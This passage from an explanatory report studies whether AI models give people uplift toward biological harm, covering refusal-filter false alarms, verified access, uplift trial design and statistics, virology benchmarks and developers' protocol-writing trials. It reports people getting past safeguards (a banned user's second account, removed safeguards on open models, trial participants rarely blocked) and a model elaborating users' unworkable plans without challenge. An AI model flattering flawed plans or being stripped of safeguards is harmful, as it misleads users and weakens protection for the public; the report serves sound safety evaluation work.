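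The threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI did not act more readily because false alarms are harmful too. A police visit can distress someone who was never going to hurt anyone.

The shooter evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI has since changed its rules for referrals and says that it would have referred this case to the police under the new ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, DW reports.

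The monitoring flagged the shooter eight months before the attack, and the failures came afterwards, in the decision about the police and in the enforcement of the ban. This case alone is a poor basis for judging the threshold, because it became known only because of the attack. The public doesn't know how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The case also doesn't establish uplift. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter information and guidance, but the claim is so far unproven.

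### When attackers are rare

False alarms are a problem for any safeguard that looks for something very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million biology questions, 100 of them malicious, and that its filter catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. The filter stops 95 malicious questions and refuses about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 5,300 goes to somebody who meant harm.

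This filter is very good by the standards of the benchmarks, with a J of 0.90, higher than that of any model in the RefusalBench table. But J compares only the share of each group that the filter refuses, not the sizes of the groups, so it doesn't reflect the half a million refusals. A better filter would help only up to a point. Even one that wrongly refused just 0.1% of harmless questions would turn away about 10,000 of them, or more than 100 for every malicious question it stopped.

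Whether 5,000 wrongful refusals for each malicious question stopped is too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A wrongful refusal may send a student to a textbook for ten minutes or delay a researcher by a week. A missed malicious question usually leads to no harm, because an attacker needs much more than one answer, but in the worst case it could contribute to an epidemic. That ratio might be acceptable for the few topics that could help cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too high for everyday laboratory questions, which is a good argument for keeping the list of forbidden topics short. The same error rates would be intolerable if the company called the police each time instead of declining to answer.

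The benefit of stopping 95 questions may also be smaller than it appears, because someone who is refused can try another model. Only 10 of the 398 dangerous questions in BioTIER reliably drew a refusal from all 52 models. SecureBio concludes that even the strictest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable and permissive open models are freely available.

### Verified access

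A company could reduce wrongful refusals by learning more about its users. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer the dual-use questions only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public chatbot and a restricted platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

In the invented example, suppose four fifths of the 500,000 wrongly refused questions came from people who could prove they worked in a laboratory. Verifying these people would let the company answer 400,000 of the questions. The company could then be stricter with everyone else without holding up much professional research.

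A credential shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had studied virology at university and might have passed a credential check while there. Marshall and colleagues add that people could share or fake their credentials and that institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. They note that checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but that nobody has yet introduced them systematically for AI and biosecurity. No such check applies to a model that people run on their own computers.

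The other 100,000 questions in the example come from people who can't prove they are learners. They might be teaching themselves biology, studying at a school with no laboratory, or working in a community laboratory that no university oversees. Some live in countries whose institutions an American company would not recognise. They often have the most to gain from a patient tutor, because they have no supervisor to ask.

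How much people learning alone would lose depends on how accurately the safeguard separates harmless questions from harmful ones. Under the rules in BioTIER, they would still get answers to all the harmless questions, including basic ones about dangerous subjects, and those cover most of what a beginner needs. But the strictest models also refuse harmless questions that are close to the boundary. A university student who is wrongly refused can verify an account or ask a lecturer, while someone learning alone may have to give up on the question or switch to a more permissive model.

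## How an uplift study is designed

Measuring uplift requires comparing people with and without a model, rather than counting how often the model refuses. A poor comparison can hide real uplift or suggest uplift that isn't there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of the time.

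### The threat, the task and the participants

A study has to start from a particular threat, because a model may help a lone beginner more than a team of experts, or help more with planning than with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues studied beginners doing laboratory work. They supplied the equipment and materials, so their trial covers knowledge and skill but not how hard it is to get supplies. A study can overstate a model's danger by testing a stage that was never the obstacle, and it understates the danger if it leaves out the stage where the model helps most. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, most of which are randomised controlled trials (RCTs). One warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

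Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot study, the task should above all be safe, even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should also be hard to complete without a model, resemble the work involved in the threat, and be split into segments so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. It should be scored by measurement rather than an observer's opinion. The pilot's own task was too easy. Most of the control group finished it, with an expert's help when they got stuck, which left little room for the group with the model to do better. A task can also be too hard. If nearly everyone fails with or without the model, the final success rate won't show whether the model helped with earlier steps.

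Nobody tests the dangerous task itself, so checking that a stand-in predicts performance on it is difficult. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing whether results on the stand-in predict results on similar safe tasks. Its example of a passing mark is that the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in those results. Researchers must still judge whether the prediction extends to the dangerous task.

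The participants should resemble the people who pose the threat. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The study set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. People who know too much may succeed without the model, which hides the uplift a novice would get, but they are also better at spotting the model's mistakes, which could exaggerate that uplift. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but half of the participants came from biological fields, so many of them were new only to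 the practical work.

### Making a fair comparison

Random assignment keeps participants from choosing their own group. If they could choose, those who were already good with AI would probably pick the model, and their skill would look like uplift. In the 2025 trial, an independent statistician assigned the participants, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. In a shared room, people with the models could have passed tips to the other group, which would have hidden some of the uplift. Chance can still put the more able people in one group, especially in a study as small as the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people in each group.

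Dropouts can also undo the benefit of random assignment. If the weakest members of one group dropped out and the analysts excluded them, that group's success rate would rise even though nobody had improved. Hong and colleagues therefore kept all 153 people in the main analysis, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

The Amazon study had three groups. One wrote a plan with the model, another wrote a plan with only the internet, and the third wrote a plan with only the internet, then revised it with the model on a second day. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure the model's help with creating a plan separately from its help with improving one. But no group spent a second day revising without the model, so the extra time might explain part of any improvement.

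Uplift is measured relative to what the control group can use. If that group had only a textbook, it would be worse off than most real people, and the study would overstate the model's contribution. If its members secretly used AI, the study would understate it. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging apps, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that participants may turn to a chatbot after hours, and that bonuses for success give them a reason to. Some researchers offer an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

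A developer can also use an existing model as the control. Reflection, which makes Beam, compared novices using Beam with novices using another model, Kimi K3, to learn what Beam's release would add. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes from this small trial that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. Comparing each model only with an earlier one can also hide a gradual rise, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If five releases in a row each raised the success rate by a fifth, each comparison would show a modest increase, but the final rate would be about 2.5 times the original.

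Vaccaro and colleagues recommend another condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person is probably just passing on its output. This condition works for written tasks but not for physical ones.

### Safeguards and training

A trial that leaves a model's safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from a hosted service. It would underestimate what someone could get from an open model, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off. Refusal training might still have made their models refuse some requests, although this probably mattered little for harmless tasks.

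Users' skill also matters, because beginners are often bad at elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Yet 40% of those given the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. One person told Paskov and colleagues that someone new to AI might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice.

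A trial with too little training underestimates what a persistent attacker could learn to do, while one with constant coaching would overestimate what most people could manage alone. It isn't clear how much the amount of training affected the 2025 result. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

### Scoring and registration

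Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. But the assessors don't need to know which participants used one. An assessor who expected the model to help might score its users' work more generously in close cases. In the 2025 trial, two couriers collected samples marked only with codes and mixed those from both groups before scoring.

Researchers should also register their main outcome and analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they can try many comparisons and report the most striking one. If a model that provides no uplift is tested on 20 outcomes, about one will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues registered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. They later changed the statistical test and lowered one threshold for success, but did both before learning who had used the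 models.

Researchers disagree about how strict the analysis should be. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model improved a score by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, for both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A strict rule is suitable for showing that a model helps, but it is a poor basis for calling a model safe because real uplift can easily fail to meet it.

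### Measuring the difference

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. The table shows three common measures for two invented trials.

| Measure | Formula | 5% rises to 10% | 40% rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | p₁ − p₀ | 5 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 2 | 2 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 2.1 | 6 |

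The risk ratio is the easiest to understand, but it is the same for these two trials, even though the model adds five successes per hundred people in one and 40 in the other. The formula also divides by zero when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial, one participant who succeeds by luck could produce that result.

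The odds ratio compares two groups' odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. It is convenient in statistical models but easy to misread. An odds ratio of 6 in the right-hand column means that the odds of success were six times as high, not that people were six times as likely to succeed.

Completion times can reveal help that doesn't show up in the final success rate. Some people never finish, so analysts often record their time as the full length of the trial. They then average the times in each group, and the uplift is the difference between the two averages.

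Researchers can also record the furthest step each person reached. The odds ratio for progress is the odds of reaching at least a given step with the model, divided by the odds without it. Hong and colleagues estimated one ratio for each task, assuming that it was the same at every step. This measure detects partial progress, but a person can get further and still fail to make anything.

Every estimate needs a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions.

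### Why trials of hard tasks often can't settle the question

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

For a rise from 40% to 80%, the required group size is 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.16, or about 20 people. For a rise from 5% to 10%, it is 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. Both models double the success rate, but successes on the harder task are so rare that luck can easily produce or hide the difference. With 75 people in each group, the researchers would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it, and they would fail to detect the doubling about four times in five.

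Stricter standards require more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power. Either change would raise the number needed from 430 to more than 700.

The 2025 trial ran into this problem. Hong and colleagues assumed from pilot work that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete all three core tasks, which meant they needed about 75 people per group. Only five of 76 people in the control group and four of 77 in the model group did so, a risk ratio of 0.79. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

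People rarely complete a whole series of tasks, even when each task is manageable. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only a one in eight chance of completing all three. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says it could detect differences more easily on single tasks and steps, where success was more common. But success on a single step is weaker evidence that someone could do the whole job.

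The difference between four and five successes was not significant, but this doesn't show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. To show that any uplift is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how much uplift would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. This interval would exclude a threefold increase but not a twofold one.

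The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies shouldn't focus on statistical significance at all, because people and settings vary too much. They prefer to observe closely how people use the model. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Such observations can explain why a model helps or fails, but release decisions also require an estimate of how much it helps, which takes a comparison with enough people.

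### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates for the three core tasks before the results were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
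|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts, median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although the groups were too small to show reliably which kind of expertise predicts best. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much the models would add. Recording these predictions showed that the result was a surprise, which people might otherwise have denied afterwards.

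The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they considered a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, their median was 0.7%. So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double their original estimate of the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many other things.

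### Problems that remain

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the 2025 trial in February 2026, written by one of the trial's organisers. Developers may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a trial takes much longer. Four leading models came out during the 2025 trial. Participants got access to two new models partway through, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. A hosted model can also change without notice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more often under the same name. With an open model, researchers can avoid this problem by continuing to use the same file.

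Researchers can partly update an old trial by studying its records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave participants wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Studying the records is much quicker than running a new trial, but it can't show whether novices would have followed the better advice successfully.

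A clean control group is also getting harder to find. Search engines and other everyday software now include AI, so a control group without any AI lacks resources that people normally use. A control group with ordinary search gets some help from AI, so the trial measures only what the tested model adds to that help. Both comparisons are useful, but they can give very different figures for the same model.

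Paid volunteers also differ from determined attackers. An attacker may keep trying for months, so a trial could underestimate the danger. But the volunteers had a working laboratory and could experiment openly, and an attacker might have neither advantage. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the trials.

Details that help other researchers check a study may also help an attacker, and companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four gave no sample size and only one released its data. If organisations are more likely to withhold alarming results than reassuring ones, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues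 suggest that government AI institutes could review study plans and keep them in a secure registry.

### Trials, benchmarks and red-teaming

Human trials are one of three main ways to look for dangerous capabilities. The other two are benchmarks, which test the model alone, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The table's cost figures for trials and benchmarks come from METR.

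| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | What the model knows or can do alone, compared with experts | Whether a person could use it to succeed | An estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, which others can rerun on new models |
| Expert red-teaming | That the model can give a particular kind of dangerous help | How much that adds to other resources, and whether a novice could get or use it | Specialists' time for each model |
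| Human trial | Whether access to the model changed success on the tested task | Effects on other tasks, users and models | $1.9 million for the 2025 trial, and more than a year's work for a team of four |

When models did worse than experts on benchmarks, their low scores helped to rule out serious risk. *ABC-Bench* is closer to real work than a written exam because AI agents must use software to complete biology tasks with several steps. The leading models match or exceed experts on it, but it doesn't test what a novice could do with the models' help.

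METR proposes running benchmarks on every new model and trials perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. It considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than finding money, and wants researchers to start piloting harder studies of how AI helps teams of experts. It also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Under this plan, a developer might release a closed model and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found substantial uplift. METR says the plan doesn't work for irreversible releases, which include open models. For those, the trial would have to come before the release.

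## Uplift on knowledge tests and written plans

Researchers can learn a good deal about uplift without a laboratory. They can test what a model knows, see whether novices answer the same questions better with its help, or have people write plans for experts to grade.

### What models know on their own

The best-known test of practical knowledge in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists in 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test's makers recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience, and that 68 of them wrote questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio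 discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the more than 500 questions written, 322 remained. These exclude the most hazardous material and cover methods that laboratories use every day.

In the usual format, a question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so a low score can reflect a lot of knowledge. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test had scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert.

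Anthropic reports a higher score, 57.4%, for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic gave its model search tools and published the best result from several versions, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and real laboratories often have more than one reasonable way to fix a problem, so specialists who score 22% aren't necessarily bad at their jobs. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models are good at it because they have learned from many people's writing. It also found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key. As models improve, it gets harder to tell whether the models or the experts are wrong in such cases.

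Open models now do about as well on these tests as GPT-5.5 did in April. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran 13 open models on the VCT and three related tests from SecureBio. The experts' scores in the table are approximate because most experts answered only some of the questions.

| Test | What it covers | Experts | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
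| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, in written answers | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The first row somewhat overstates the open models' performance. Reflection used only the 107 questions without images from a revised July 2026 version of the VCT, while GPT-5.5 took the full original test. Reflection also used a newer release of the pathogen test. Even so, all 13 open models beat the experts' score on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, so keeping a model closed no longer keeps this kind of knowledge scarce.

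Models don't beat experts on every test. On ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in 2026, compared with 54% for experts.

A more basic objection is that a novice might never get far enough to ask such questions. SecureBio partly agrees but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. Measuring how often beginners reach that point would require a trial with people.

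### The first trials with people

Two trials published in 2024 found no significant uplift. The first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, had 36 participants, from novices to experts, plan hypothetical biological attacks. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored slightly higher. Participants used the public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them.

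OpenAI ran the other trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and compared those who had GPT-4 and the internet with those who had only the internet. Graders marked their answers out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that was more willing to answer, so refusals don't explain their small gains.

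These null results did not last, mainly because the models improved. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT came out in February 2024, after both teams had finished their studies. Participants were therefore getting advice from models that would have done worse on the test than a typical specialist. By the following year, o3 was scoring about twice the specialists' average.

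The results were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because all four of OpenAI's differences were in the model's favour and a trial of that size can easily miss a modest effect.

However, newer models haven't helped in every trial. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt describes asking trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological hazard that was new to them. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model's false statements misled some of those who used it.

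### Novices with several models

SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, found clear uplift in a trial with 57 biology novices. The novices worked through eight sets of tasks on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with several leading models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They worked on longer problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models. The longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants with access to models could choose among them, including o3, Gemini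 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of scores. Average accuracy was roughly 3.4 times as high with models, rising from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices who had them were still wrong more than four times out of five.

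The average also hides big differences between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment-design task in *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices did no better with models on the long-form virology problem. Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the method, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the relevant knowledge rather than understanding it. But only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

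Experts' scores were available for four of the eight task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. Scale AI goes too far in presenting the findings as evidence that a model can sometimes stand in for years of study. Most of the questions had fixed answers, and novices could spend up to an hour and a half on each, while experts spent 15 to 30 minutes. The result does show that, with a model's help, people without training can now answer questions that specialists find hard.

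The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Many participants evidently trusted a weaker model or rejected correct answers from the best one. Someone with more practice might get considerably better results from the same models, so the trial probably understates how much the models could help with this kind of task.

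Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception, with novices using models scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. This is poor evidence that novices improve on what a model can do alone, because some participants had found the full questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on the test early.

How the models helped participants is less certain. Participants most often rated explanations and finding information as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse participants' notes, they found that access to models was associated with many more corrections of major errors and no clear change in how often people explained things for themselves. They suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the gain than participants realised. This fits the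 idea that diagnosis is especially valuable to someone working alone, but the estimate is very imprecise.

Participants were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were completely confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. Such a mistake loses a mark on a test, but in a long project it could waste weeks of work on a plan that was never going to succeed.

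### How much the safeguards got in the way

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models had little difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic conditions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentage makes it seem.

The 89.6% figure comes from a language-model analysis of participants' notes, and is the share whose notes gave no sign of difficulty. Nobody asked participants directly whether safeguards had stopped them, and a person who met a refusal and moved on might not have written it down. The same analysis tagged 22% of participants in the internet-only condition as having met a refusal from a model, although they were not supposed to be using one, so either the labels are unreliable or some people broke the rules. The published percentages also correspond to 77 cases,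 more than the 57 people in the trial, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

The VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material. Participants' success on its tasks shows that models will share a lot of dual-use knowledge with strangers, but not that they would help someone who revealed a plan to cause harm.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people more than refusals do, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Wrong answers could waste an attacker's time, but a student who asked the same question would get the same false answer and have no reason to doubt it.

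### How far to trust the result

The trial is good evidence that models in 2025 greatly improved novices' scores on biology questions, with gains on most of the task sets. The exact size of the effect is less certain because ten people produced nearly all of the data on the written and multiple-choice tests, with about two attempts at each question. The overall figure also combines their results with those of the other participants, who mostly did one long task each under a different design.

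Participants knew whether they had a model, and they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The lack of a bonus removed a reason to cheat, but it may have led some in the internet-only condition to give up early on questions that looked hopeless. All were novices in biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so an ordinary beginner might have gained less.

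### Developers' trials of written plans

Answering a question about one failed experiment is much easier than planning a whole project. Anthropic has therefore run a series of trials in which people write plans with its models and experts grade them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

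Anthropic ran a trial of this kind when it assessed Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to classify the model as more dangerous than its predecessors. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for stricter protections, so it released the model with those protections. A few months earlier, Anthropic had said that even the best plan in its trials contained mistakes that would make it fail.

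In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for six other developers. It evidently didn't count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial or one that Meta said it had run for its open Llama 4 models. Meta gave no results, so there was almost no public evidence from such trials on open models.

In later, harder trials, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons and gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked 18 critical points, where any single error would make the whole procedure fail. The table shows the average number of these critical failures.

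| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best ones had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. Small differences between models mean little in groups of this size. Users of Opus 4.6 had more critical failures in their protocols than users of the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days rather than four to use their 16 hours. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists seem to have added little.

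The overall marks show clearer uplift. Biologists with Mythos Preview reportedly averaged 0.64 of the total, about 1.7 times the 0.37 averaged by those with only the internet. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, gives a lower figure of 0.27 for a control group, but this may be the separate control group from the Opus 4.5 trial. Users of Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as that group, which would be about 0.53 if the group averaged 0.27. If it averaged 0.37, they would have scored 0.73, which is above the highest score in the notes.

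If this reading is right, users of Mythos Preview scored higher than users of Opus 4.5 but showed less uplift as a ratio, because the control group they were compared with also scored higher. That control group had only six members. A company that looked only at the ratio could conclude that its newer model was less dangerous, even though people using that model had written better protocols.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to develop a detailed scenario for a biological catastrophe using Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged that no scenario was both likely to succeed and heavily reliant on the model's help. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. In separate testing, more than a dozen specialists found the same weakness, along with a tendency to suggest complicated methods where simple ones would do. Failing to challenge bad ideas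 seriously limits the model's usefulness to someone who starts out confidently wrong, because it adds detail to the plan without correcting it.

Most of these specialists thought the model would save an expert meaningful time. Several said it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that people are also least likely to notice mistakes there. Novices are even less likely to notice them.

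### More recent models

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still concludes that the model doesn't reach its threshold for helping people develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. But it calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that the next version probably remained below the threshold but objects to how much that conclusion depends on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the tests, and only three gave their views on chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although outside organisations had examined other risks. A second opinion is worth having because even the scores on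 graded plans depend on the judgment of the experts who wrote the marking scheme and decided what counts as a fatal mistake.

Reflection's trial of Beam and Kimi K3, both open models, involved much less experienced people. Its 20 participants had no scientific or technical education and no more than undergraduate-level schooling. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan, with only their assigned model to help. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

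Reflection treats that person as an outlier, which is reasonable when estimating an average. But an attack needs only one capable person, so the highest scores may matter more than the typical one. If a model is useless to nine novices but gives the tenth most of a workable plan, the average score will still be low. The trial can't show whether the model helped that one person this much, because it had no internet-only group for comparison and the person may have been unusually able.

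### From a plan to an attack

Even someone with a perfect written plan may be unable to carry out an attack. Anthropic makes this point about its own trial, noting that the procedure remains difficult for experts even with a flawless protocol. A written plan also doesn't show whether the writer could get the materials and avoid being caught, so plans could score highly with almost no change in the chance of an attack.

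A counterargument is that planning mistakes have also been a barrier. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that few people could misuse expert knowledge because it has been hard to gain. A model that reliably caught errors like the one that may have stopped Aum Shinrikyo would remove an obstacle.

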